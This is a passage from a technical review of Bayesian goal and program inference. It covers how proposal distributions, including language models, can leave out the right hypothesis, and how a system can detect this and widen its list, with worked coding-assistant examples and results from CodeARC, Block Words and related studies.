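Open-ended SIPS matched or beat exact inference with both planners, although it considered far fewer words. This is possible because exact inference still relies on the program's own prior and planner to score every word, and both are approximations. The researchers chose the words and designed the actions, so the words did not follow the prior and the actions did not come from the planner. Changing the planner raised the accuracy of exact inference by .033, more than the gap between exact inference and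 open-ended SIPS with either planner.

If the scorer overrates some wrong words, leaving them out helps. Suppose it gives the right word .15 and divides the other .85 among hundreds of words. If a run proposes the right word and others that total .25, the right word gets .15/.40, or .375, after normalising. If half the runs find the right word and the other half give it nothing, its average is .19, which is better than .15. A short list improves the average when it includes the right word more often than the scorer's probabilities imply. A proposer that completes visible towers could do this if the towers hold clues that a rough planner misses.

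The measure itself also favours short lists. In the coding example, the correct posterior gives the user's actual goal an average probability of

.227² + .273² + .409² + .091² = .302

An assistant that always gave C (delete the tests of retired features) a probability of 1 would average .409, which is higher than the correct posterior's score, even though it would be certain of a wrong goal 59% of the time. Open-ended SIPS's small lead over exact inference is therefore weak evidence that its probabilities are better.

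The average also doesn't show how much single runs vary. With the slower planner, lengthening the list from 2 words to 50 increased average accuracy only from .186 to .203, but it reduced the standard deviation from .225 to .055. With two words, a single run could easily give the right word a probability near zero or a very high one.

#### What the weighting adds

Scoring can make up for a weak proposer if there are enough proposals. With a cruder proposer that always completed a random tower, the accuracy of proposals alone fell by half, to about .07. Open-ended SIPS still reached about .16 with five or more proposed words, compared with .16 to .18 with the better proposer. With only two words, its accuracy fell from .153 to .115.

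These results don't isolate the effect of dividing by Q. The researchers compared open-ended SIPS to a baseline that uses unscored proposals and to exact inference, but not to a version that scores the proposals without dividing by Q. The improvement over the unscored baseline could come mostly from the planner, or from remembering earlier guesses, which that baseline doesn't do.

#### An improbable word and a rarely proposed one

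In one scenario, the right word was "chump", and the researchers designed the actions to make "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability by the 10th step, despite its low prior. Most people didn't think of it until the 12th and last step, and open-ended SIPS with a list of two words didn't propose it until then either.

Evidence can overcome a low prior, but it can't raise the probability of a word that was never proposed. Suppose each proposal has a 1 per cent chance of being "chump". Drawing two proposals after each of nine steps would miss the word 83 per cent of the time, while drawing 50 would miss it about 1 per cent of the time.

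The evidence can still help indirectly by changing what the proposer suggests. As the tower comes closer to spelling "chump", the proposer becomes more likely to suggest that word, but by then an assistant has little time left to help.

The proposer was a letter model, so the experiment can't show which goals a modern language model would miss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply knowledge of which subgoals go together, but they leave this to future work.

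### Guessing a program from examples

The second study used real language models as proposers. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 1,114 Python functions from programming exercises that range from beginner tasks to competition problems. A system sees a few inputs and outputs of a hidden function, can ask for its output on other inputs, and must then write a program that does the same thing. Chan and Cotterell treat the hidden function as the program a user has in mind, and hide its name.

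The system samples 64 programs from a language model and groups those that give the same outputs on 64 test inputs. It then asks about the input whose answer it expects to be most informative, and discards every program that the answer contradicts. When the effective sample size falls below four, it draws new programs from the language model, which is now given the answers so far. It stops when one group has more than half of the total weight, and returns a program from that group.

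Chan and Cotterell tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each way when the system started with one example and could see up to 30. The last column gives the success rate of the same language model working alone as an agent that chose its own questions. Unlike the Bayesian system, the agent could also submit up to two finished programs and get a counterexample if one was wrong.

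| Model | No sampled program fits | Settled on a wrong program | Right program | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49 | 34 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 40 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 52 | 23 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30 | 36 | 33 | 25 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 13 | 63 | 24 | 6 |
| Ministral 8B | 40 | 42 | 17 | 24 |

The Bayesian system did better than the agent with every model except Ministral. Part of the largest model's advantage may come from the test inputs, which the researchers generated from ten examples even when the system saw only one. When they generated the inputs from only the visible example, Qwen2.5 32B's success rate fell from 34 to 28 per cent in a three-run comparison, while the other models' rates changed by at most 2 percentage points.

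#### Two ways to fail

In 13 to 49 per cent of runs, no sampled program agreed with all the answers, so the right program must have been missing from the remaining candidates. In another 34 to 63 per cent, the system settled on a wrong program. Olmo had the fewest runs without a fitting program but the most that ended on a wrong one.

Depending on the model, 52 to 72 per cent of the runs that settled on a program chose a wrong one. The chosen group had more than half of the weight in every run that settled, so fewer than half of the choices should have been wrong if the weights had been well calibrated and the groups fine enough.

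Some of the errors occur because the groups are too broad. When Chan and Cotterell raised the number of test inputs from 2 to 256, the system identified the right group less often, but a program from the right group was more likely to be correct.

All six models had overconfident priors, which explain more because they end the search early. In runs that returned a program, the system had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, so it had usually asked one or two questions.

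Chan and Cotterell give two explanations for the wrong answers: the language model put too much probability on a plausible alternative that the few questions asked did not rule out, or the sample never contained a correct program. They do not report how many failures each explains. This matters to a designer because a better prior or a stricter stopping rule would help in the first case but could not supply a missing program.

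The benchmark may also explain part of the overconfidence. Chan and Cotterell point out that its functions may not be the ones people would find plausible. If real users more often wanted the obvious program, the same prior would be closer to correct.

### Importance weights compared with equal weights

Chan and Cotterell also tested what importance weighting adds by comparing it with giving equal weight to every program that fitted the answers. They ran this comparison three times on 100 problems.

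| Model | Examples, equal weights | Examples, importance weights | Right, equal weights | Right, importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.2 | 16.7 | 13% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 13.1 | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.0 | 10.1 | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5 | 9.2 | 30% | 30% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.8 | 6.3 | 26% | 23% |
| Ministral 8B | 14.4 | 13.2 | 20% | 19% |

Importance weights required significantly fewer examples for all six models, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The test was too small to detect a modest difference in accuracy, since the 95 per cent intervals extended as far as 14 percentage points in either direction.

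The two methods start with identical weights because the first programs come from the prior. The weights differ only after the system has drawn new programs from a language model that has seen more answers, so a run that settles before then can't show any effect.

The saving in examples is also hard to interpret, because the averages appear to count the full 30 examples for each failed run. In the main experiment, successful runs used fewer than three examples, yet the averages were between 6 and 16. Llama 3.2 3B failed in 49% of runs, so counting 30 examples for each failure and 2.5 for each success gives .49 × 30 + .51 × 2.5 = 16.0, close to the reported 15.8. The other five models also fit this rule closely. If it applies to the comparison of weights too, saving 1.0 to 2.5 examples could simply mean that about 4 to 9 fewer runs in 100 ended without a program.

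Importance weights could reduce such failures without making the answers more accurate. The weights can differ greatly between programs, so a single program may hold more than half of the total weight and end the run. Equal weights usually take longer to produce a majority, and each further question may rule out all the remaining programs. Since accuracy did not clearly rise, many of the additional runs that finished may have returned wrong programs. The experiment therefore shows that importance weights make the system stop sooner, but gives little evidence that they help it choose the right program.

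### More samples, better questions and other prompts

Chan and Cotterell varied the sample from 2 to 256 programs for three models, on 100 problems. As the sample grew, the system needed fewer examples and its accuracy rose, and accuracy had not levelled off at 256. This supports the view that missing programs cause many of the failures, because a larger sample includes a correct program more often. But even with 64 programs at a time, the system made 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem, compared with 5 to 10 for the agent.

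A version of the system that only sampled programs was right 15 to 22 per cent of the time. It drew 112 programs, kept those that fitted the single example and returned one from the largest group. The full system, which sampled about as many programs but also asked questions, was right 17 to 34 per cent of the time. The improvement was significant for five of the six models.

Which questions the system asked mattered less than whether it asked any. Chan and Cotterell compared four ways of choosing which input to ask about next, including picking one at random. For any one model, the success rates of the four methods differed by at most 6 percentage points. Runs with the most informative questions needed about one fewer example than runs with random ones. An informative question can only distinguish between programs that the language model has already proposed, so it helps little when all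 of them are wrong.

They also tried four prompts at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.3. In one prompt, they told the language model that it would receive the same request many times and should treat its answer as a random draw from all the rules that fit, in proportion to their plausibility. In another, they told it to pick an interpretation that need not be the most popular. No prompt was best for every model.

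Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 18 percentage points for Ministral, 15 for Llama 3.2 3B and 7 to 12 for the rest. Chance accounts for some of this, since each result came from about 100 problems and the gap is between the highest and lowest of 24 results. Ministral did worse at temperatures above 1.1, and Llama 3.2 3B did worst with the shortest prompt. Higher temperatures may produce more varied programs, but they can also produce more broken ones.

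### Do stronger models miss fewer hypotheses?

The six models were small even by the standards of 2025. Wei and colleagues had already tested larger ones on the same functions, without Bayesian scoring. The success rate rose from 13.7 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 26.7 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 18 models tested, at 52.7 per cent. The *CodeARC* project page reports results for the same 18 models, but not for the much stronger ones released since.

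Even o3-mini often proposed a plausible but wrong program. Wei and colleagues checked its first attempts after it had seen at least ten examples. These fitted the initial ten examples in 67.6 per cent of cases but were correct in only 38.9 per cent, so about 4 in 10 of the programs that fitted were wrong. A scorer that used only those ten examples could have distinguished them from the right program only through its prior.

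Tests of newer models measure how many valid hypotheses they can find. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles for which a computer can list every valid answer. In one, the model sees how disturbing one part of a network affects the others, and proposes networks that would behave this way. In another, it sees a structure of blocks from above and proposes three-dimensional structures that would look the same. The researchers asked for as many answers as there were valid ones, and the model could see its earlier answers.

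On the smaller versions of these two puzzles, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found nearly every answer. When the number of valid answers was raised to 160 networks and 125 structures, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 still gave only valid answers, but they repeated themselves and found 58 to 79 per cent of the possibilities. A program with no memory that picked at random from the valid answers, with equal chances for each, would find about 63 per cent in the same number of draws. The models therefore gained little from seeing what they had already suggested.

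In a third puzzle, models had to propose logical formulas that relate parents' traits to those of their offspring. On the hardest version, GPT-5 found 48 per cent of the valid formulas and Claude Opus 4 found 24 per cent. Neither changing the temperature nor requesting three times as many answers reliably helped. When more answers were requested, Claude Opus 4's share rose by about 2 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 10.

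CodeARC, where larger samples brought steady gains, measures something different because it requires only one correct program. Chen and colleagues counted every valid formula, including those that a model hardly ever produces. In one set of formula puzzles, none of seven models found a valid formula with more than three operators. If a model consistently omits complex formulas, tripling the number of answers mostly produces more simple ones. A Bayesian system could still do well if the complex formulas were also improbable, but these scores don't account for the formulas' probability.

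#### When the right rule is on the list

None of these tests of stronger models used Bayesian scoring. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) used it with Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose rules. The task was a version of the number game, in which a learner asks whether particular numbers from 0 to 100 belong to a hidden set. The system weighted each proposed rule by its prior times its likelihood and did not divide by Q.

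The system failed to find two of 12 rules within 50 questions, no matter how it chose the questions. The two rules were "one less than a prime" and "twice a square minus 2". Chari and Pattanaik conclude that asking good questions cannot recover a rule that the language model almost never proposes.

One of their runs went wrong for a different reason. The hidden rule was "multiples of 4", and the system at first gave it a probability of .83. It then asked about 64 and 32, learned that both were in the set, and switched to "powers of 2" with a probability that rounded to 1.00. It did not return to the right rule until three questions later, when it learned that 36 was also in the set.

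The right rule was on the list from the start, so the proposer did not cause the error. The likelihood treats each yes as a random example of the rule, so it favours rules that include fewer numbers. There are 26 multiples of 4 from 0 to 100 but only 7 powers of 2, so each yes multiplies the odds of "powers of 2" over "multiples of 4" by 26/7, and two yeses raise them nearly 14-fold. But the system had chosen 64 and 32 itself, and the answer would have been yes under either rule, so the two answers were no evidence for one over the other.

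A goal-inference assistant could make the same mistake. If it asks a user whether a file is obsolete, the user's yes is less informative than the user opening that file unprompted. Dividing by Q would not correct this error, because the error is in the likelihood.

### What the two main studies can show about goals

Block Words is closer to goal inference because the hidden answer is what a person is trying to achieve and the evidence is what the person does. CodeARC uses a language model to suggest hypotheses, which makes it more like current systems. Neither combines goal inference with a language model proposer, so the failure rates on CodeARC don't estimate how often an assistant would miss a user's goal.

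They could be too high for that purpose, because a program must be right in nearly every detail, while an assistant needs only a goal that leads to the right action. A single input and output also give less information than a request in ordinary words. A function name such as "is_palindrome" describes the function's purpose, much as a request describes a goal. In the tests of Wei and colleagues, all 18 models did better when they could see the function's name, and o3-mini's success rose from 52.7 to 59.5 per cent.

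A missing goal may be harder to notice than a missing program. On CodeARC, one wrong output eliminates a program, so the system can detect a problem when no candidates remain. Evidence rarely eliminates a goal, so an assistant whose list lacks the right goal can become more confident in a wrong one. If the candidates were goals instead of programs, some of the runs that visibly failed on CodeARC would end in a confident wrong answer.

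The two studies also can't test a prior over users' goals, because researchers chose the words in Block Words and the functions in CodeARC came from programming exercises. A language model could match real users' goals better or worse than it matched these words and functions.

Studies of natural behaviour often avoid the problem of missing goals by fixing the list beforehand. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) infers where pedestrians and vehicles are heading from recordings of real intersections and roundabouts. Its method keeps several destinations as candidates while the path is ambiguous, but it assumes that the observer knows every possible destination. That assumption is reasonable at a junction because the exits are easy to count.

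## How can a system notice missing goals and propose more of them?

When the possible goals are the exits of a road junction, they are easy to list, but a system that handles open-ended requests needs a way to notice when the right goal is missing. The posterior can't show that a goal is missing, because normalising makes the listed goals' probabilities add up to one however badly those goals explain the evidence. The system has to check the scores before normalising, how often the proposer's draws repeat, or information from outside the proposer.

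### Does any listed goal explain the evidence?

A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use this case to show how evidence can strongly favour one of two hypotheses even though both are wrong. Five positives are about three million times as probable in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, so Bayes' rule makes carelessness almost certain. But even in a careless kitchen, their probability is only 0.00032.

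The inspector then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. Even if she gives this explanation a prior of only .01, its posterior is .98.

A fit check measures how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis before normalising. It needs a standard of comparison, because any detailed record of behaviour is improbable. For example, a user may have hundreds of files to open, so opening any particular one is unlikely under every goal. In the careless kitchen, five negatives would have been 1,024 times as probable as the five positives observed, which makes the result suspicious.

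*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds this comparison into inverse planning. The robot infers a person's preferences along with β, a parameter for how reliably the person takes the route that best fits those preferences, instead of fixing β in advance. If β is low under every hypothesis, none of them explains the person's behaviour much better than random choice would.

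In the corridor example, a step away from the exit has a probability of .50 if β is 0, .27 if β is 0.5 and .02 if β is 2. Suppose these three values start out equally probable and the exit is the only goal on the list. After one step away, the probability that β is 0 rises from .33 to .64. After four such steps in a row, it reaches .92. The robot should then suspect that the person is heading for something else.

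Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot arm that carries cups to a table. The robot can represent three concerns, which are moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. When a real person guided the arm close to the table, somewhat unsteadily, the robot identified the right concern with fairly high values of β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a concern not on the list. The robot assigned almost equal probability to all its hypotheses and favoured the lowest values of β.

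*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and Fisac, 2018) had earlier applied the idea to people correcting a moving robot arm by pushing it. The robot learned less from a push that served none of its known objectives well. In a user study, this led the robot to draw fewer lessons that the person had not intended.

#### What to do when nothing fits

A robot working jointly with a person can stop and ask when the most probable β is below a threshold under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot doing its own task might instead ignore the input and carry on. That is reasonable if the robot's original objective was sound, but the coding assistant would be wrong to do it. If the assistant listed only A (repair the code) and B (get a passing build today) and ignored the file the user opened, it would rely on the prior, which gives A a probability of .625,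 and start a repair that the user probably doesn't want.

A fit check can also pass when much of the posterior belongs to missing goals. With only A and B listed, opening the list of retired features has a probability of .20 under B, which is not suspiciously low, even though the two missing goals have half the posterior. If the user then opens test files from a retired feature, each has a probability of .10 under B. Two together have a probability of .01 and three have .001, so the check would probably fail only after two or three files.

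Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for a person's slight carelessness. This happens more easily when the robot has many hypotheses, because one of them will usually fit a single input fairly well. Only more input can show that no hypothesis fits all of it. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few possible concerns.

### Goals that appear only once

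Repetition among the draws gives a different clue. If most suggestions have appeared several times, the proposer probably has few new ones to offer. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number. If n₁ goals have appeared exactly once in N independent draws, the estimated probability that the next draw is a new goal is

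n₁ / N

The reason is that a goal with proposal probability q appears exactly once with probability Nq(1 − q)^(N − 1). Dividing by N and adding up over all goals gives

Σ q(1 − q)^(N − 1)

This is the expected proposal probability of the goals still unseen after N − 1 draws. For 20 draws from the coding assistant's proposer, the estimate averages .026, and the true figure averages .024.

The estimate measures the probability that the proposer suggests a goal not yet seen, but the system needs to know how much of the posterior is missing. Suppose the draws have produced only A and B. The proposer suggests C (delete the tests of retired features) with probability .09 and D (find out why the tests fail) with probability .01, so the unseen proposal probability is .10, while the missing posterior mass is .50. The two differ because the proposer rarely suggests the goals that the evidence supports,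 and counting its suggestions cannot correct for that.

The estimate from a single run is also unreliable. A run of 16 A and 4 B contains no goal that appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0 instead of .10.

If the system knows Q, it can add up the importance weights of the goals that appeared exactly once and divide by N. On average, this estimate equals the total prior times likelihood of the goals still missing after N − 1 draws, which is the quantity the system needs. But the estimate is still 0 for the run of 16 A and 4 B, because no goal appeared exactly once. It can also be too high. In a run of 20 draws that misses no goal but finds D only once, D's weight of 2.0 makes the estimate .10, which is close to the .11 that would be missing if the draws had found only A and B.

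Counting different wordings of the same goal separately also distorts the estimate. If ten suggestions all have different wordings, the estimate is 1, even if seven mean A, two mean B and one means C. Merging suggestions with the same meaning first gives .10. The estimate is best used to decide whether more draws from the same prompt are worthwhile. A low value is a reason to change the proposer or the prompt, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

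### Keeping some probability for "none of these"

A system can add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if every listed goal is wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn trace this idea to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who proposed it in 1970 as a way for Bayesian reasoners to keep an open mind.

Suppose the coding assistant lists A and B and gives "none of these" the remaining prior of .20. It also assumes that a user with some other goal would open the list of retired features with probability .25. The products of prior and likelihood are .05 for A, .06 for B and .05 for the catch-all. Adding the catch-all lowers B's posterior from .545 to .375, so an assistant that acts only when a goal's probability exceeds one half would no longer act.

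When the proposer later suggests C, the assistant can take C's prior of .15 out of the catch-all's .20, leaving .05. The odds between A and B don't change, and C gets a posterior of .42, close to the correct .409. If a new goal should have a larger prior than the catch-all has left, the catch-all's original prior was too small.

#### The catch-all's likelihood

One could object that .25 is arbitrary, because the catch-all does not describe any behaviour that would determine how probable the evidence is under it. Shimony declined even to give the catch-all a prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, and either use undefined symbols for its prior and likelihood or calculate every probability on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true.

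Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) object in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that it is unclear what an undefined probability means. An unknown number limits how much prior probability later hypotheses can receive from the catch-all, but a symbol with no value may not. An undefined value also does little to help an assistant decide whether to act. The assistant can still calculate that B is 1.2 times as probable as A, but it could do that without the catch-all.

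Trying several values is more useful. The table keeps the prior at .20 and changes the likelihood.

| Likelihood under "none of these" | Posterior of "none of these" | Posterior of B |
|---|---|---|
| Not included | 0 | .545 |
| .05 | .083 | .500 |
| .25 | .313 | .375 |
| .55 | .500 | .273 |
| 1.00 | .645 | .194 |

The assistant would act on B only if the likelihood were below .05, so it can decide not to act without knowing the exact value. As evidence accumulates, the decision can start to depend on that value. Suppose the user opens three test files from a retired feature. If the assistant assumes that a user with an unlisted goal would open each file with probability .25, B's posterior falls to .07. If it assumes .10, the posterior is .54, and if it assumes .05, the posterior is .90.

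Past records can provide a less arbitrary value. Suppose that 22 per cent of the users who made this request in the past opened the list of retired features. A and B together account for .11 of that .22, so the other goals account for the remaining .11. Dividing this by their prior of .20 gives a likelihood of .55, which makes the posterior of B exactly right even if nobody knows what the other goals are.

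With records of only 100 users, chance could easily move the 22 per cent to 18 or 26, which would change the estimated missing posterior mass from .50 to .39 or .58. Even .39 is high enough to stop the assistant from acting. A harder problem is that few systems will have records of many users who did the same thing after the same request. A language model could estimate how common the behaviour is, but a model that fails to propose C may also underestimate how often users open the list.

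### Testing the proposer on cases with known goals

If a system later learns what a past user wanted, that goal is effectively a draw from the true posterior for that user's behaviour. The proportion of such users whose goal was not on the list therefore estimates the average missing posterior mass. For requests like the example, a system that builds its list from 20 draws should miss the right goal in about 14 cases out of 100. This test needs neither Q nor a scorer, but it gives an average over many requests and can't identify which current request has an incomplete list.

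Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain why draws from outside the proposer are useful. The average log importance weight is at most log P(e) when the draws come from the proposer, and at least log P(e) when they come from the true posterior. In the example, converting the two averages to probabilities gives .125 and .42, on either side of the true P(e) of .22. The gap between the averages measures how far the proposer is from the posterior. If the proposer could never suggest C, the average from its own draws would still look ordinary, but the average from posterior draws would be infinite.

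Their experiments show that the two directions can rank proposers differently. They trained a small language model in several ways to write stories that a classifier would label toxic, and measured each version's mismatch with the target distribution, where 0 is perfect. The version trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had a lower mismatch than one trained with the researchers' own method when each was tested on its own stories (.98 against 1.11), but a higher mismatch when both were tested on stories from the target distribution (1.32 against 1.07). Testing a proposer only on what it produces can therefore favour one that leaves out more.

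A designer without records can test the proposer by drawing a goal from the prior, simulating a user with that goal, and showing the proposer only the user's behaviour. The simulated goal is then a correct posterior draw for the simulated world. But if a language model supplies the prior and simulates the user, the test will miss any goal that the model tends to omit.

### Mixing in a second proposer

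Once a designer knows that a proposer is too narrow, one remedy is to take some of the draws from elsewhere. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture, which Hesterberg proposed in 1995 and Owen and Zhou developed further in 2000. If 80 per cent of draws come from Q and 20 per cent from a second distribution R, the proposal probability becomes

Q′(g) = .8 Q(g|e) + .2 R(g)

If R gives the four goals equal chances, Q′ is .61 for A, .21 for B, .122 for C and .058 for D. D's weight falls from 2.0 to .34, so a single draw of D no longer dominates a run. Even if R is useless, the large-sample effective sample size can't fall by more than a fifth, because Q′ is always at least .8 times Q.

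The importance weight must divide by Q′ for every draw, whichever proposer produced it, so the system has to calculate each goal's probability under both proposers. Dividing only by the probability under the proposer that suggested the goal can still be correct on average, but it brings back the large weights. A system that merges repeats and scores each distinct goal once needs neither probability.

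A system can spread its proposals evenly over all goals only if someone has listed them. It can't choose evenly from an unlimited set, and choosing evenly among all possible sentences would produce gibberish. The method also works less well when the list is long. If a fifth of the draws are spread evenly over 800 possible words, each word gains only a .00025 chance per draw, so a word that the main proposer never suggests would take about 4,000 draws to find on average.

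Records of what earlier users wanted are one substitute. Another is the same language model, prompted with only part of the evidence. Suppose the prompt mentions that the user opened the list of retired features but omits the request to sort out the failing tests. The model might then propose A, B, C and D with probabilities .05, .10, .60 and .25. The table compares these options when each supplies a fifth of the draws.

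| Second proposer | Effective sample size | Chance of missing C in 20 draws | Chance of missing D in 20 draws | Average missing posterior mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | .15 | .82 | .14 |
| Equal chances for all four goals | 51% | .07 | .30 | .06 |
| Records of earlier users' goals | 40% | .12 | .70 | .11 |
| Prompt with only the opened file | 66% | .01 | .30 | .04 |

The records help least because D is rare among both users and the model's suggestions. The partial prompt does best because the full prompt gives too little weight to the opened file, though its probabilities are invented for the example. The scorer must use all the evidence, whichever parts of it the prompt contains.

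Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' word-guessing experiment suggests that the choice of evidence matters most when there are few proposals. With lists of two words, their program gave the right word an average probability of .163 when it proposed words that would complete the tower the person had just added to, and .118 when it proposed words that would use blocks the person had just uncovered. With lists of 50 words, the averages were .176 and .165. A system that can make only a few proposals should probably base some of them on the person's latest action.

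#### When wider proposals make inference worse

A second proposer can also add wrong hypotheses that fit the data. Qin and colleagues modeled the children in their box puzzle by mixing a fixed set of simple rules with a generator of new ones. The generator kept every key-box pairing that had worked and chose the other pairings largely at random. The researchers weighted each initial hypothesis by its prior divided by its proposal probability.

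The fixed set included the correct rule, with a prior of .02, and versions of the model without the generator always ended with that rule. The full version did so in only about 20 per cent of simulations, because it could open all the boxes using separate pairings that did not apply to new boxes. This made it more like the children, which was the purpose of the model, but an assistant would have been better off without the generator. But the comparison favours the fixed set, since a real designer can't be sure that the set contains the right answer.

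### Asking for unusual or dissimilar goals

A designer can also change the prompt to get a wider range of proposals, for example by asking for goals unlike those already listed. Suppose the assistant has found A and B, and the language model leaves them out while keeping the relative probabilities of the other goals the same. The next suggestion is C with probability .9 and D with probability .1. One such request always finds a missing goal, whereas ten more draws from the original prompt would find neither C nor D about a third of the time.

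Real models may follow the instruction less well. When asked for a list, models give many answers that they omit when asked for a single answer, but they can repeat themselves even when they see their earlier suggestions. No single prompt worked best on CodeARC. These tests used factual questions, puzzles and programs, so it is uncertain how much such prompts help models suggest users' goals.

The request also changes the proposal distribution. C had a probability of .09 under the original prompt and .9 under the new one, so dividing by .09 would give it ten times its proper weight. The new probability is hard to calculate because it depends on the earlier draws, so scoring each distinct suggestion once is simpler. If the prompt asks for improbable goals, the scorer must not treat a suggestion's presence on the list as evidence that it is probable.

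Scoring unusual goals takes more computation and can also lower the posteriors of plausible goals. Suppose the prompt adds ten far-fetched goals to the four in the example, and careless scoring gives each a prior of .01 and a likelihood of .20. Together they add .02 to the total, and C's posterior falls from .409 to .375. A hundred such goals would reduce it to .21. Language models tend to produce many wrong readings when asked for every reading of a question, so a designer who widens the list also needs a scorer that can give bad candidates very low scores.

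### Proposing again as evidence arrives

New evidence can make an overlooked goal easier to suggest. A system may propose goals again after every action, as the word-guessing program does, or only when something seems wrong. Proposing after every action takes more computation because the system must calculate the likelihood of each past action under each new goal. With 10 new goals after each of 12 actions, it needs 780 likelihoods, compared with 120 if it scores 10 goals from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce this computation by reusing earlier calculations.

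Some systems, such as Chan and Cotterell's, propose again when the effective sample size is low. Qin and colleagues' rule-based model does so when it falls below half the number of hypotheses. This test suits programs, because a low value usually means that few candidates are left. It is less informative for goals, because the value can be low whether or not the list is complete. After the user has opened three test files from a retired feature, a complete list gives C a probability of .989, and a list of only A and B gives B .993. The effective sample size is close to 1 in both cases.

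These cases differ in fit, meaning how well the listed goals predict the user's actions. Before the user opens the third file, the complete list gives that file a probability of about .58, while the list of A and B gives it about .10. A run of poorly predicted actions is therefore a better reason to propose goals again. Qin and colleagues' language-model version instead uses fit to choose which hypothesis to revise, and after every trial it has the language model revise the one that fits worst. This limits the number of calls to the language model, but the best of several bad hypotheses can stay on the list.

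A system can propose more goals without becoming slow. Chan and Cotterell's system made several times as many calls as the agent working alone, but it took 102 to 258 seconds per problem, while the agent took 289 to 991. The agent's calls produced much longer texts. The comparison of times is only rough because the researchers ran the two on different computers.

When a system adds a new goal, it should score the goal using its original prior and the likelihood of all the evidence. If the system uses importance weights, it must divide by the goal's probability under the prompt that produced it, because later prompts contain more evidence and so have a different proposal distribution Q.

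#### Goals written to fit what has already happened

Giving a proposed goal full credit for past evidence is risky if the proposer has seen that evidence. After the third file, a language model might suggest that the user wants to open exactly these files in this order. Under that goal, the user's behaviour so far has probability 1. If the scorer gives the goal a prior of .01, its posterior is about .34 when all four original goals are also listed, and C falls to .66.

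Sterkenburg and de Heide show that such hypotheses can do lasting damage to a system's predictions. In one of their examples, a process produces a 1 nine times out of ten and a 0 otherwise. A false hypothesis that fits ten typical results perfectly needs a prior of only about 1 in 200 to reach a posterior above .10. If new hypotheses like this keep arriving, each predicting a 0 next, the system's predictions may never settle on the right value, even though the true hypothesis is on the list. They prove that the problem disappears if the number of new hypotheses is limited.

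They remedy this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for past evidence. The system sets the hypothesis's likelihood for that evidence equal to the probability the system had given the evidence, so the hypothesis starts at its prior and only later evidence changes its probability. They also cap the combined prior of all new hypotheses at a fixed reserve.

This protection would make the coding assistant slower to become confident in C. If it added C after the third file, C would start at .16 instead of above .99. One more retired test file would raise it to .53, and a second to .87, but the user may expect a result without doing anything more. For a short request, it is probably better to count the past evidence but reject goals that merely repeat the user's actions, and to limit how many times the system proposes goals.

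### Asking the user an open question

Keeping some probability for "none of these" also gives the assistant a reason to ask an open question, which can reveal a goal that no proposer has suggested. If "none of these" has a prior of .20 and a likelihood of .25, acting on B is worth .375. Asking "Do you want a proper repair or a quick fix?" is worth .69 before the penalty for asking, because it helps only if the user wants A or B. Asking "What would you like me to do?" is worth 1 if the user answers clearly. Without "none of these", both questions appear worth 1, and the assistant has no reason to prefer the open one.

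Adding the goal that the user names can greatly change the probabilities. Suppose the user replies, "get rid of the tests for things we dropped", which has a probability of .8 under that goal, C, and .05 under each of A and B. If the assistant adds C and scores all three goals on the file and the reply, C's probability is .93. B's probability stays at .545 if the assistant scores only A and B, because the reply is equally probable under both.

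An open question takes more effort to answer than a choice between two options, and a reply such as "just fix it" may not distinguish between the goals. Bobu and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how robots should ask for varied input and show people what the robots have learned. Showing the user the current list of goals may help with both, since a user who sees only "repair the code" and "get a passing build today" can say that neither is right.
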